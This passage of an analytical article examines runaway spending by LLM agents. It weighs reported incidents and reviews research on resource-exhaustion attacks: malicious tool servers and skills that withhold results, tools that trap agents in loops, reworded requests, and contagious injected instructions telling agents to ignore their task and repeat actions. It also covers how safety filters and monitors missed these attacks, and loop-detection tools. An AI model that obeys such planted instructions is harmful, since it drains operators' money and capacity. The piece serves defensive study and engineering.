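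The story remains unverified. GetOnStack was developing a platform to prevent this kind of failure, and ZenML warns that the account is also a product pitch. PolicyLayer looked for confirmation and found several first-person posts that seemed to share one original author. It could not find a named corporate victim or a conventional post-mortem, though it thinks the dollar figure appears genuine. okodi and PolicyLayer also sell or are building products for this problem, and neither adds independent evidence.

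The reported costs and timing are also hard to reconcile. ZenML and okodi give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. okodi attributes the remaining $21,342 to infrastructure and computing costs that the original report did not itemise. An 11-day loop that ended in the fourth week can't have started before the last few days of the second, so it probably explains little of the sevenfold rise between the first week and the second. Some of the money may have gone on other faults. ZenML's summary lists some that the author had met or observed, including agents that loaded whole sets of documentation for every request and cost $1,350 a day instead of a projected $30.

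A five-figure bill is still possible. Two agents that send a message every ten seconds for 11 days exchange about 95,000 messages. If the program summarises the history at 50,000 tokens, as in the earlier compaction example, those messages would cost roughly $11,000 to $22,000.

The reported cause of the loop has also changed as the story spread. The reviewer exchange was okodi's acknowledged guess at what might have happened, but PolicyLayer repeats it as part of the incident. In Carpenter (2026), *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, all four agents are in an "infinite retry loop". The incident has now been used to illustrate mutual clarification, a reviewer that never approves the work, and repeated retries, so it is poor evidence for any one of them.

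### The $1.6 million weekend

An even larger figure comes from a story about an unnamed company's contract-review service. Each document costs the company $1.58, which covers five passes through a model, a check for risks and a summary. The company opens the service to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools. On a Friday evening, an agent hits a timeout and starts retrying. By Monday morning the service has processed one contract a thousand times, and the same pattern across a thousand contracts brings the bill to $1.6 million.

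Zuplo, which sells software for controlling access to online services, presents this in *API Cost Protection* as an incident that happened in early 2026, crediting an article in the trade publication SD Times. But a blog's repost of that article, Breaking News' *The $1.6 Million Weekend* (2026), tells the story in the present tense and names no company. apidays' *Community Spotlight*, a newsletter, calls it an example shared by Derric Gilling, whose analysis Zuplo quotes. Unless someone identifies the company, the story is best read as an illustration.

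The total is $1.58 times 1,000 retries times 1,000 contracts, so a single contract accounts for $1,580. Zuplo's opening lines attribute the full $1.6 million to one agent that made just over a thousand calls, which overstates the amount by a factor of about a thousand.

Gilling's lesson is that "a token rate limit measures throughput, not waste", because a slow loop stays under the limit while it spends money for hours. That holds for one contract, since a thousand retries over the 63 hours from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning is about one every four minutes. But processing the full batch of a million documents in that time means handling more than four per second, with about 22 model passes per second. A rate limit might well catch that, even if it missed each contract's loop separately.

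Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, describes Andrew Nesbitt's "CVE-2026-LGTM" as a "hypothetical incident report". In the report, whose name imitates the numbering of public vulnerability records, two code-review agents argue over whether a software package is malicious and spend $41,255 on 340 comments. That is $121 per comment, which at $4 per million tokens would mean reading about 30 million tokens to write each one.

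## How attackers make agents spend

An agent chooses its next step based on the text it receives, which includes the user's request, the descriptions of its tools, and whatever those tools and other agents send back. Anyone who can write part of that text can try to make the agent do more work than the task needs. The attacker doesn't need the operator's password or access to the model, and doesn't pay for the extra work.

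### What the attacker controls

The most direct attack is to send a public agent a question worded so that answering it takes more steps. Anyone who can use the agent can do this, but the attacker has to send every such request and may reach a limit on requests per account.

An attacker can influence an agent without contacting it, through text the agent collects while working. A web page, email or spreadsheet can contain instructions aimed at any agent that reads it, and the model may follow them as if the user had written them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

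An attacker can also supply the tools an agent uses. The model reads a tool's description before deciding whether to use it, and the tool's replies go into the agent's history, so whoever runs the tool can influence the agent through both. In OpenClaw, the framework behind Ash and Flux, users can install skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. The agent follows a skill's instructions much as it follows its owner's. One malicious tool or skill can affect everyone who installs it, and the attacker pays nothing extra for each victim.

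Attackers can also use other agents, either by running one that talks to the victim's or by getting a message to one agent that the others will also read. A stranger started the relay between Ash and Flux with only a chat channel.

### Why a correct answer can hide the cost

Most checks on an agent test its answers. If the shop's agent from the first example finds the parcel after forty tool calls instead of two, the customer gets the right answer a little late, and the agent passes an automated test that compares answers with known solutions. The monthly bill goes up, but it covers thousands of runs, so the rise can look like ordinary growth in use. Several research teams have therefore designed attacks that leave the answer intact. An attack that breaks the task also costs money, but the operator is likely to find it sooner because customers complain.

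### A tool that withholds its result

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, attacked agents through a tool server that uses the Model Context Protocol. An ordinary tool returns its result on the first call. The malicious version keeps the same name and function, but its description requires two more inputs, a step number and a long list of filler that the model must write out in full. Until the agent reaches the last step, the server replies that the work is in progress and requests the next step. If the agent shortens the list, the server reports an error and requests the same step again. After the last step, the server returns the same result as the ordinary tool.

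The filler is expensive because the model has to write it, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. Providers and programs usually cap the output of a single model call, here at 16,384 tokens, which limits any attack that relies on one long answer. An attack that spreads the filler over several calls can reach the cap on each of them. The tests allowed six tool calls, for a maximum of about 98,000 tokens.

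The researchers ran six models on their own machines, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, with 464 queries from two collections of tool-use tasks. Ordinary queries averaged between 87 and 1,298 output tokens, depending on the model and the collection. Under attack, the averages rose to between 57,255 and 90,298, an increase of about 65 to 658 times.

The factor of 658 is so large partly because Mistral Large normally wrote only 87 tokens, compared with 57,255 under attack. Another model, Seed-32B, had the smallest factor but wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, so it would have cost its operator more. The factor also counts only output, so it overstates the rise in cost. At the prompt size and prices of the earlier two-agent example, an ordinary Mistral query with two model calls would cost about 4 cents, nearly all of it for reading instructions. The attacked query would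 cost about $2.09, roughly 50 times as much, including $0.94 for rereading the instructions and the filler.

Task success stayed fairly high. With the ordinary server, the agents solved 84% to 100% of the queries. Under attack, 76% to 96% of the queries both triggered the long process and ended in a correct answer. For a given model and collection, the figure under attack was 2 to 19 percentage points lower. The real loss of correct answers may be smaller, because that figure excludes runs in which the agent answered correctly without falling for the attack.

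The attack also took capacity from other users. Ordinary work that the researchers ran on the same machine during the attack slowed to about half its usual speed. The model keeps the text it is processing in graphics card memory, and the share of this memory in use rose from under 1% to between 35% and 74%. An operator that runs its own models might notice only that everything had become slower.

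Zhou and colleagues used an automated search to find the most effective wording for the tool's messages, but an attacker could attack without it. A handwritten version still made the models write between 33,000 and 71,000 tokens per query, though it was less reliable. On Qwen-3-32B with one of the two collections, 51% of queries met both conditions, compared with 81% after the search.

For comparison, the team also tried OverThink, an attack by Kumar and colleagues (2025) that plants a difficult decoy puzzle in text the model retrieves, such as a web page. The model reasons at length about the puzzle and still answers the user's question. The test tasks involved no retrieval, so the team put the puzzle in the request. Average output rose to at most 13,053 tokens, and it barely rose on Llama 3.3. A page that provokes long reasoning once can use many tokens, but a tool that the agent has to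 keep calling uses far more.

These figures come from a simulator where tools returned placeholder data and each task needed only one tool. The agents could also produce the filler only by writing it, which makes a large difference.

### A malicious skill on commercial models

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) put a similar step-by-step process into an OpenClaw skill and ran it on three commercial models. The skill presents the process as a check that the data provider requires before releasing fresh data. A companion script rejects incomplete lists and releases the real result after the last step. An attacker could publish such a skill in OpenClaw's public registry, where users can install it with one command, or tamper with a dependency of an existing skill.

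| Model | Ordinary input tokens | Input tokens under attack | Factor | Highest cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 57,363 to 218,697 | 4.3 to 16.4 | $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 147,991 to 154,844 | 2.7 to 2.9 | $0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 | 229,354 to 310,394 | 3.8 to 5.1 | $1.01 |

Each range covers three strengths of the attack, from two steps with a list of 50 numbers to five steps with a list of 2,000. The models gave the correct result at every strength, except that Claude failed at the strongest after using the most tokens. The ordinary figures are medians for comparable normal requests, so the comparison is looser than one between the same task with and without the attack.

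The factors are much smaller than in the simulator because the agents had a command line. They could produce the list with a short script instead of writing it out token by token. DeepSeek did this early, and Gemini did it after writing parts of the list itself. No median exceeded 5,333 output tokens, less than a tenth of the lowest average in the simulator. Dong and colleagues then changed one number in the list at every step so that the agent could not reuse an old list. DeepSeek read the new number from each reply and updated its script.

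Most of the remaining cost came from input, because each extra step made the model reread its instructions, its installed skills and the growing history. OpenClaw includes the description of every enabled skill in the prompt on every call, so even a harmless skill that the agent never uses adds a little to the cost of each turn.

The costs in the table are upper limits because they ignore discounts for cached text. About 95% of Claude's input in the strongest attack was cached, so if cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the attacked request would cost about 21 cents instead of $1.01. The ordinary request would also cost less, about 5 cents instead of 19, so the attack would still multiply the cost by about 4.5, compared with 5.4 without the discount.

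A single attacked request is therefore affordable, but repeated ones can become expensive. Dong and colleagues switched off scheduled jobs to limit their own bills. If each of OpenClaw's 48 daily check-ins triggered the weakest version of the attack on Claude, the operator would pay about $38 a day at undiscounted prices, compared with $9 for ordinary requests.

How much the user would notice depends on the interface. A chat window may show every repeated tool call. A terminal that displays only short progress messages can hide them, and the skill instructs the agent to write such messages. In two example runs, the attack added 24 seconds on DeepSeek and 56 seconds on Gemini, delays a user could easily blame on a slow service. With a scheduled job, the user may see nothing until someone reads the logs.

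### Tools that send the agent in circles

The attacks above end after a fixed number of steps, but Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, built tools with no real stopping point. They added 14 malicious tools to an agent's normal set. Some tell the agent to produce the same text again with more repetitions, and others suggest side tasks, such as testing unusual cases or exploring alternative solutions. One group leads the agent through stages such as analysis, validation and refinement, then back to the first. Each call looks like a step a careful person would take, so the cycle is visible only in the whole sequence.

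The agent could solve the task without any of the 14 tools. It loops only because their text convinces it that the work is incomplete. The attacker deliberately creates the same kind of loop as the reviewer that always asks for more.

The team first tested Qwen-Code, a coding agent, on seven programming problems that every model could solve without added tools.

| Model | Normal tokens | Tokens with malicious tools | Factor | Cost at $4 per million |
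|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | $1.38 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | $26 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | $11.60 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | $6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | $135 |

The last column prices every token as uncached input, which overstates what these models cost but shows the scale. MiniMax has the highest factor, but GLM used five times as many tokens. Several runs ended only because they exhausted their computing allowance, and produced no answer.

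In a simpler, general-purpose agent with 100 ordinary tools, the factor reached 14.6 at most. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. On difficult science questions, most models were nearly as accurate as before while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. Three models fell below 10% accuracy on a set of short programming exercises, and three lost more than 33 percentage points on competition mathematics. Lee and colleagues suggest that coding and mathematics need repeated checking, and that each check is another opportunity for the tools to redirect the agent. An operator would probably notice the failed programs before the bill, but would see nothing wrong with the science answers.

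For two of the tasks with GLM-4.7, mixing the malicious tools with ordinary ones nearly doubled the factor compared with the malicious tools alone. The researchers think the ordinary calls break up the repetition and make the loop less obvious to the model.

The set-up favoured the attacker. The 14 malicious tools made up nearly a quarter of the coding agent's 58, which is a lot for one user to install. The limits were also very loose, at 1,000 turns per session and a tool-call depth of 20 per turn. The figure of 142 therefore reflects what a model may do with almost no restrictions.

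### A reworded request

The attacker in *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) can only send requests. The method rewrites a question so that it keeps its meaning but leads the agent to use more tools. In preparation, one model rewrites 17 sample questions, a second comments on the rewrites, and a third turns the successful ones into general rewriting strategies. The attacker can then rewrite any new question in one step. The rewrites don't name the tools, and a filter can't catch them by looking for instructions to repeat an action, because they contain none.

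The tests covered 1,775 tasks, six models and four agent frameworks. With a limit of 15 tool calls per task, the agents made 1.0 to 3.3 extra calls on average, depending on the model. With a limit of 40, they made 0.9 to 3.6. In the framework comparison, which used two of the models, accuracy rose or fell by less than three percentage points.

Li and Wang count an attack as very successful if it adds more than one call, but the extra cost is small. With 5,000 tokens of instructions and 500 tokens added per turn, a sixth turn would cost about 4 cents at the example prices, or more with an expensive tool. Some tasks were affected much more than the average. On Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of tasks that reached the 15-call limit rose by 26.5 percentage points. The paper doesn't report tokens or money, so it gives no amplification factor comparable with the others.

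An attacker can make an agent spend more by rewording a request, without any malicious tool or page. An operator would find it hard to prove that this was an attack, because a nervous customer who asks an agent to double-check everything sends much the same request.

### Attacks that pass between agents

In *Breaking Agents* (2024, published at a conference in 2025), Zhang, Tan and colleagues started with a single agent. They added an instruction to the user's request telling the agent to ignore its task and repeat its previous action many times. In 144 simulated test cases, the attack raised the task failure rate of agents running on GPT-3.5 from 15.3% to 59.4%. The rate rose from 9.1% to 32.1% on GPT-4 and from 10.5% to 88.1% on Claude 2.

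The team also built two working agents, one that handled a Gmail account and one that analysed spreadsheets, and hid the instruction in the material they read. The email agent fell into a loop in 20% of cases, and the spreadsheet agent never did. This indirect injection was much less effective than putting the instruction in the request, which succeeded in 90% and 85% of cases respectively.

In the multi-agent tests, the attacker controlled one agent and used it to try to disrupt another. The loop spread in 30% of cases when one email agent wrote to another, and in 80% when a spreadsheet agent prepared results for an email agent to send. The spreadsheet agent had resisted instructions in its own files, but an attacker who controlled it could still use its output to disrupt the email agent, which was easier to mislead. A system's resistance therefore depends on every agent that reads another's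 output.

*Breaking Agents* measured failed tasks, not cost. It relied mostly on the agent's judgement of whether it had finished, with spot checks by people.

*CORBA* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from *Beyond Max Tokens*, tested what happens when the instruction also tells each agent to pass it on. The name stands for "contagious recursive blocking attacks". An infected agent sends the instruction to every agent it can reach and keeps returning the same useless response, which keeps the instruction in its own history. The researchers called an agent blocked once it did nothing else. They tested groups of agents in two frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, and infected one agent at random.

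In groups where every agent saw every message, the attack blocked between 22% and 100% of the agents. The share was somewhat lower in larger groups. With ten agents, it ranged from 30% on GPT-3.5 in AutoGen to 92% on GPT-4o mini in CAMEL. The attack peaked in fewer than two turns on average. These averages were identical for all four models, so they probably reflect the order in which the agents spoke more than differences between the models.

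The team then restricted who could talk to whom.

| Layout | Agents blocked | Turns to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 78% to 88% | 5.5 to 6.7 |
| Cycle | 85% to 98% | 4.4 to 5.5 |
| Tree | 57% to 92% | 4.9 to 7.6 |
| Star | 92% to 98% | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Random | 67% to 75% | 5.8 to 6.3 |

The star layout, in which one central agent connects all the others, failed fastest. It is a common design for a coordinator with several subagents. In a separate test with six agents in open conversation, the attack blocked nearly all of them within 20 turns.

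The comparison attack used the instruction from *Breaking Agents*, with an added request to involve the other agents. It blocked between 32% and 82% of agents in the restricted layouts. CORBA's advantage was less consistent in shared conversations. With five GPT-3.5 agents in AutoGen, CORBA blocked 22% of agents and the comparison attack blocked 74%.

A blocked agent does no useful work, so the attack is very visible. The paper did not measure token use or spending, which depend on how long the system keeps calling its agents. Ten agents that each post one 500-token message a round for 20 rounds produce 200 messages. At the sizes and prices in the earlier two-agent example, that would cost about $46 without caching.

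Since 2024, researchers have tested the *Breaking Agents* instruction on GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, using it as the comparison attack in the CORBA study. The 2026 studies above examined tools, skills and reworded requests for single agents, and none repeated the email experiments on a newer model.

*From Shield to Target* (2026) describes attacks on the safety check between agents in a multi-agent system. Many systems send every message through a guardrail, a service that uses a model to decide whether the message is safe to deliver. One guardrail often serves all the agents, so anything that makes its checks use more computation affects every conversation. In tests with LangGraph, a widely used framework for connecting agents, and the guardrail software NeMo Guardrails, malicious text in tool results and agent messages increased token use by up to 115.8 times.

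*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), which lists threats but reports no measurements, describes an attack on systems in which agents subscribe to a shared topic and receive every message posted there. One malicious message triggers a model call for every subscriber, so 50 subscribers make 50 calls. If each of them posts a reply to the same topic, each reply reaches the other 49, and the next round has 2,450 calls.

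### The attacks side by side

The studies measured different things, so the factors below don't rank the attacks.

| Attack | Entry point | Models | Effect on resources | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | Tool server | Six, including Llama 3.3 70B | 65 to 658 times the output tokens | Correct and fully attacked in 76% to 96% of queries |
| *Clawdrain* | Installed skill | Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 to 16.4 times the input tokens | Correct in eight of nine settings |
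| *Overthinking Loops in Agents* | 14 added tools | Open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.5 to 142.4 times all tokens in a coding agent | Little change on science questions, severe losses in coding |
| *Sponge Tool Attack* | Reworded request | Six, including GPT-4o mini | 0.9 to 3.6 extra tool calls | Accuracy within three points |
| *Breaking Agents* | Request, email or another agent | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2 | Not measured | 32% to 88% of tasks failed in simulation |
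| *CORBA* | One infected agent | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash | Not measured | 22% to 100% of agents blocked |
| *From Shield to Target* | Text that a guardrail checks | Not compared here | Up to 115.8 times the tokens | Not compared here |

### What a token budget would change

A run budget checked before each call would limit every attack that works by prolonging a run. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues tested caps on tokens per session and on tool calls. Both limited the worst case, but the attack still succeeded in most runs on most models because it used as much as it could of whatever the cap allowed.

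How much that helps depends on how far the budget exceeds the cost of an ordinary run. Operators need some gap because ordinary runs vary, by up to 30 times for the same prompt in the earlier evidence. A budget of 30 times the ordinary cost would allow every Clawdrain run and the average run on three of the five models in the coding-agent test. It would cut short the runs on MiniMax and GLM, which had the largest cost increases. It would also stop the attack on Mistral Large, which reached about 50 times the ordinary cost, at 30 times. The effect of Sponge Tool Attack is too small for any reasonable budget to catch, and it was about the same whether the agents could make 15 tool calls or 40.

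Stopping a run early saves the operator money, but it can leave the customer with an error instead of an answer. The malicious server in *Beyond Max Tokens* returns nothing useful until the last step, so an agent that runs out of money before then has no answer to give. Stopping is still usually better than letting the run continue, because people notice errors.

A run budget also doesn't limit the number of runs. If 1,000 customers a day set off a malicious tool and each run has a budget of 50 cents, the operator can spend $500 a day on queries that would normally cost $40. With several agents, the budget has to cover them jointly, because ten blocked agents with $5 each can spend $50.

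Lee and colleagues tested NoWait, a method that stops a reasoning model from producing the words it typically uses to start second-guessing itself. Token use still rose by up to 15.4 times. NoWait shortens each step, but these tools increase the number of steps. The study didn't test stricter turn or depth limits.

### What filters caught

Some filters look for text with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is to a language model, because many early attacks were near-gibberish. The attacks here use ordinary sentences. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the malicious messages scored between 11 and 15 on three detectors, well below the cut-offs of 39 to 94, which were set by the highest-scoring ordinary tool description. CORBA's instruction was almost indistinguishable from normal text.

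Asking a model whether the text is dangerous did little better. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, two models built to spot unsafe content and a self-check by the agent each flagged under 3% of attacked runs, though they often caught the OverThink attack. A monitor reading the agents' messages intercepted fewer than a quarter of CORBA attacks. In *Breaking Agents*, a self-check for harmful instructions never caught the loop attack. A version that asked specifically about instructions meant to cause a malfunction caught 20% of loop attacks when it was given the full request and none when it was given only the malicious part.

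These results are weaker evidence against filters than they look. The CORBA monitor's instructions covered violence, pornography and safety hazards, but not requests to repeat oneself. The two safety models were built for similar purposes. A filter that checked for pointless work might catch more, and simply comparing each message with the previous ones should catch a CORBA agent that keeps sending the same response. Neither Dong and colleagues nor Li and Wang tested a filter.

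A model-based filter also adds a model call for each message it checks, and *From Shield to Target* shows that an attacker can make those calls expensive. The filter therefore has to share a budget with the agents it protects.

### How newer models respond

The oldest results are the least likely to apply to newer models. They come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, which were already old when the 2026 studies began, and developers now train models to resist the familiar trick of telling them to ignore the task and repeat an action. Zhang and colleagues concluded that more advanced models resist better, since GPT-4 failed about half as often as GPT-3.5. But Claude 2 failed most often, and three models are too few to establish a trend.

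Clawdrain gives a better view of recent models, and its results are mixed. The agents found a way to produce the filler with far fewer output tokens. They still followed the malicious process, reread everything at each step and, in Claude's case, used more tokens on trial and error. A capable model may carry out a pointless procedure efficiently without questioning its purpose.

Li and Wang claim that their attack grows stronger as agent frameworks become more capable. On Qwen2-VL-7B, their score for the attack rises steadily across the four frameworks, from 2.17 to 2.99. On GPT-4o mini, however, the attack scores highest on the second framework, not the most capable one, so the evidence for the claim comes from one small model.

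The newest commercial models remain largely untested. Claude Opus 5.5, whose prices the earlier examples use, is more recent than any model in these experiments. One reason is that Lee and colleagues avoided models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because deliberately causing loops on a company's live service could break its terms of use. Dong and colleagues did use such services, with their own accounts, and closely watched the bills. An operator can test its own system the same way, and would learn more from the result than from a factor measured on somebody else's.

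## Finding unbounded loops before deployment

A developer can find many loops in a system's design and code before any agent runs, and can then test the limits that are supposed to stop them. The steps are:

1. Draw every agent, tool and event trigger, with an arrow wherever one can start or feed another.
2. List the cycles, grouping those that share agents.
3. Write down what ends each cycle.
4. Check that this bound covers the whole cycle and that nothing a model writes can extend it.
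5. Force the cycle to repeat in a test and confirm that the bound stops it.

### Drawing the system and listing its cycles

A diagram of the system should include tools and triggers as well as agents. Each tool needs an arrow from the agent that calls it and another back to that agent, because the result feeds the agent's next turn. Each trigger needs an arrow from whatever can set it off to the agent it starts.

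Arrows that run through shared data, such as the ticket queue described earlier, are easy to miss. A developer can find them by listing every place each agent has permission to write, then checking what reads from each place and what a write there triggers.

Some cycles don't appear in source code. Lee and colleagues made agents loop using tools that no line of code connects, so installing one more tool can create a new cycle. But every such cycle passes through the agent's model, so a single cap on the agent's turns limits them all.

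Listing every cycle becomes impractical in larger systems. Ten agents that can all message one another form 1,112,073 different cycles of two or more agents. A reviewer can instead find each group in which every agent can reach every other, directly or through other agents, and check what limits the group as a whole. One counter for all messages in the group covers every cycle in it. Separate caps of 20 messages for each of the 45 pairs would also stop the agents, but only after up to 900 messages.

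### Naming what ends each cycle

A loop that ends when "the agents finish the task" has no bound, because a model decides when the task is finished. Suppose a shop has a support agent that drafts replies, a reviewing agent, a refund agent, and an agent that summarises comments on tickets. The program stops each agent after ten turns, but it restarts the count whenever it starts a new copy of the agent, so this limit alone does not cap the total number of turns.

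| Cycle | What ends it now | Weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent repeatedly looks up an order | Ten-turn cap | None | None needed |
| Reviewing agent returns drafts to support agent | Reviewer approves | A model decides | Program stops after four drafts |
| Refund agent and support agent delegate questions to each other | Ten-turn cap on each copy | Each delegation starts a new copy | Program limits the depth of delegation |
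| Summarising agent reacts to its own comments | Nothing | Every summary triggers another | Trigger ignores comments written by agents |

The ten-turn cap that works for order lookups does not work for mutual delegation. After making the repairs, the developer still has to work out the worst-case cost. If every draft starts a new copy of the support agent with its own ten-turn cap, four drafts allow 40 turns in total, so a cap that covers the whole cycle can still allow more turns than the developer can afford.

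### How IAL-Scan checks source code

*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents IAL-Scan, a program that automates much of this check. It analyses an agent's source code without running it and supports Python projects built on eight frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI.

An infinite agentic loop is a failure in which a feedback path repeatedly triggers costly or state-growing actions without an effective stopping bound. A feedback path is a route by which a step's output leads back to the same step. A state-growing action adds to what the program carries from one pass to the next, such as the message history. The scan looks for code that would allow such a loop, so it can find the fault in a project that has never looped.

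The first difficulty is that frameworks express the same behaviour differently. One developer writes a loop, while another registers two agents and a routing function and lets the framework do the looping. IAL-Scan therefore translates every project into a common representation, which records the parts of the code that run, the conditions that decide whether to repeat, the calls to models, tools and agents, the changes to stored state, and any bounds or exits. Rules for each framework add connections that aren't explicit in the source code, such as handoffs. If the scan can't work out what a piece of code will call, it marks the target as unresolved and may miss a cycle that runs through it.

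The scan uses this record to build a dependence graph, which keeps only the elements that matter to loops, with arrows showing how one can lead to another. It then finds the groups of connected elements described above. It ignores exits and bounds at this stage, so it still examines loops that appear to have an exit. It keeps a group only if an agent can reach it and it contains model, tool or agent actions, other costly calls, or growing state. It also drops common harmless loops, such as code that reads search results page by page.

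For each remaining group, the scan identifies what controls whether the loop repeats, which may be a fixed count, a model's output, a tool's result, an outside condition, an error or a mixture of these. It then checks whether a bound limits the repeated path itself. A turn cap inside one agent doesn't count if an evaluator can keep returning work to that agent. The scan accepts framework defaults and configurable limits as bounds, so anyone who changes those settings has to recheck the limits.

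Finally, a language model, GPT-5.5 by default, reads the code around ambiguous cases and can discard false alarms. It can't add findings.

### The loop in bisheng

One confirmed unbounded loop is in bisheng, an open-source agent project. The loop is inside a wrapper, code that passes requests to a Moonshot model, so a diagram of bisheng's agents would probably not show it.

The wrapper calls the model and reads the finish reason, a label on each reply that shows why the model stopped writing. If the label is "tool calls" and the model has asked for a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history it sends with the next call. It keeps calling the model for as long as the label is "tool calls" or empty.

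The loop ends when the model stops asking for a tool. IAL-Scan doesn't count this as a bound because the model controls it. The code has no cap on tool calls or passes, and no timeout. Its break command ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tools requested in one reply. If the first tool requested is something other than web search, the wrapper adds nothing to the history and sends the same prompt again. A counter in the wrapper would bound both the repeated tool calls and the repeated prompts.

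### What the scan found

Hou and colleagues ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 agent repositories from GitHub, containing about 33 million lines of Python. The scan flagged 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 discarded all but 74. Two of the researchers read each of the 74 independently and agreed on 70 before discussing the rest. They confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects by reading the code rather than by running the loops. The other six cases had an effective bound that was hard to trace, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default limit of three iterations.

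At least 14 of the 68 failures involve several agents. These are group conversations without an effective turn limit, found in 13 projects that the paper doesn't name. Another five failures, in four projects, involve delegation, evaluator feedback or repeated agent runs. The paper's two detailed case studies are both retries by a single agent. In LiteRAG, a planning component keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one that the program can read and accept. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, an empty reply makes the program add a request for "a real output" to the history and call the model again.

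The paper reports no responses from developers, so there is no indication of how many of the 68 the maintainers accepted or fixed.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but the rest may not be safe. Hou and colleagues excluded loops that merely make no progress and are undetectable from the code, such as when an agent keeps running new but useless searches under a very high turn limit. They also assumed that tools are trustworthy, which rules out the malicious tool servers and skills described earlier. The scan did not cover other programming languages and frameworks.

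To estimate how many loops IAL-Scan missed, its evaluation also ran the coding agent Codex and direct prompts to GPT-5.5 on the 264 projects where the scan had found candidates. These alternatives flagged 239 places that IAL-Scan had not reported, and seven were real failures. The scan had therefore found 68 of the 75 known failures in those projects, or 91%. The true share could be lower, because Codex hit a time or error limit on 75 projects and the direct prompts covered only about a third of the Python files. Nobody checked for missed loops in the 6,285 projects where the scan had found no candidates.

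The language-model filter was also inconsistent. In three runs of the whole process, the code analysis produced the same 340 candidates each time, but the filter kept 68, 64 and then 60 of the confirmed failures. A developer checking one system could reasonably skip the filter and read every candidate, since the 264 projects averaged only about 1.3 candidates each.

Asking a coding agent to look for unbounded loops is a workable first check for a team without a specialised scanner. Codex found 50 of the 68 failures this way, but it also raised 90 other alerts, most of them false. The comparison favours IAL-Scan because all 68 failures came from its own output.

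### Searching for resource abuse with AgentDoS

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on many automatically varied inputs and watching for failures. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) describes AgentDoS, a fuzzer for agents. It looks for requests that fill a server's memory or disk, not for high token bills.

AgentDoS first searches the source code for places where an agent stores data and determines whether the agent releases that data after one exchange, at the end of the session or never. It drops the places that user input can't affect or that have a size limit. For each remaining place, a language model writes an ordinary request meant to make the agent run that code. AgentDoS runs the request and scores it on how close it came to the target and how much memory or disk it used. The model then rewrites the highest-scoring requests to use more memory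 or disk. If data lasts only for a session, AgentDoS keeps sending requests in the same session. Otherwise, it starts a new session for each request. It reports a flaw when the agent stops responding.

Luo and colleagues tested 20 popular open-source agents on the minimum hardware each required and found 36 flaws in 16 of them. One agent limited each session to about ten messages and each download to 30 seconds, long enough for a file of roughly 300 MB. But it never deleted the files, and neither limit applied across sessions, so about 34 downloads over four sessions would fill a 10 GB disk.

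Luo and colleagues reported all 36 flaws to developers, and 15 have received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in public vulnerability records. After one report, AutoGPT's developers limited each download to 100 MB and each run's working folder to 1 GB, and AutoGPT now deletes the folder when the task ends. Ten large runs at once could still fill a 10 GB disk, so operators would also need to limit simultaneous runs.

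Testing an agent took about six hours on average and used $44 of model calls. Luo and colleagues report that AgentDoS found 94.7% of the flaws, or 36 of 38. The two misses came from a random sample of 103 places that AgentDoS had not flagged, about 5% of all such places. At the same rate, the unflagged places would contain roughly 40 missed flaws in all, and AgentDoS would have found only about half the flaws. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but 94.7% is probably too high.

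AgentDoS found nothing in bisheng, even though IAL-Scan found an unbounded loop there. Both results can be correct, because a loop can run up a large bill without filling the server's memory or disk. A developer worried about bills could use AgentDoS's search method but score requests by tokens or tool calls instead.

### Testing with deliberate faults

A developer who has found a cycle can test its bound by simulating the fault that would keep the cycle going. This technique, called fault injection, needs no special software beyond fake versions of the tools and agents involved.

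| Fault | How to create it | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent error | A tool returns the same error to every call | Attempts stay within the retry limit, and the run ends with a clear failure |
| Endless related items | Every search result lists five new topics | Total searches stay within the limit for the whole run |
| Peer that always replies | A scripted agent answers every message with a question | The conversation ends at its message limit and doesn't restart |
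| Reviewer that never approves | A scripted reviewer rejects every draft | Drafts stop at the limit, and a person receives the last one |
| Late success | A service finishes its work after the caller's timeout | The service's own records show no more jobs than the retry limit allows |
| Self-triggering output | An agent saves its work in the folder it monitors | One input produces one output, even after several more checks |

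The permanent-error test is meant to prevent failures like one Churchill (2026) describes in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, citing a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant. An agent at a financial company was correcting errors in an accounting ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value and its formatting tool failed. The agent kept trying to fix the entry and made more than 15,000 paid API calls in under an hour, costing about $50,000.

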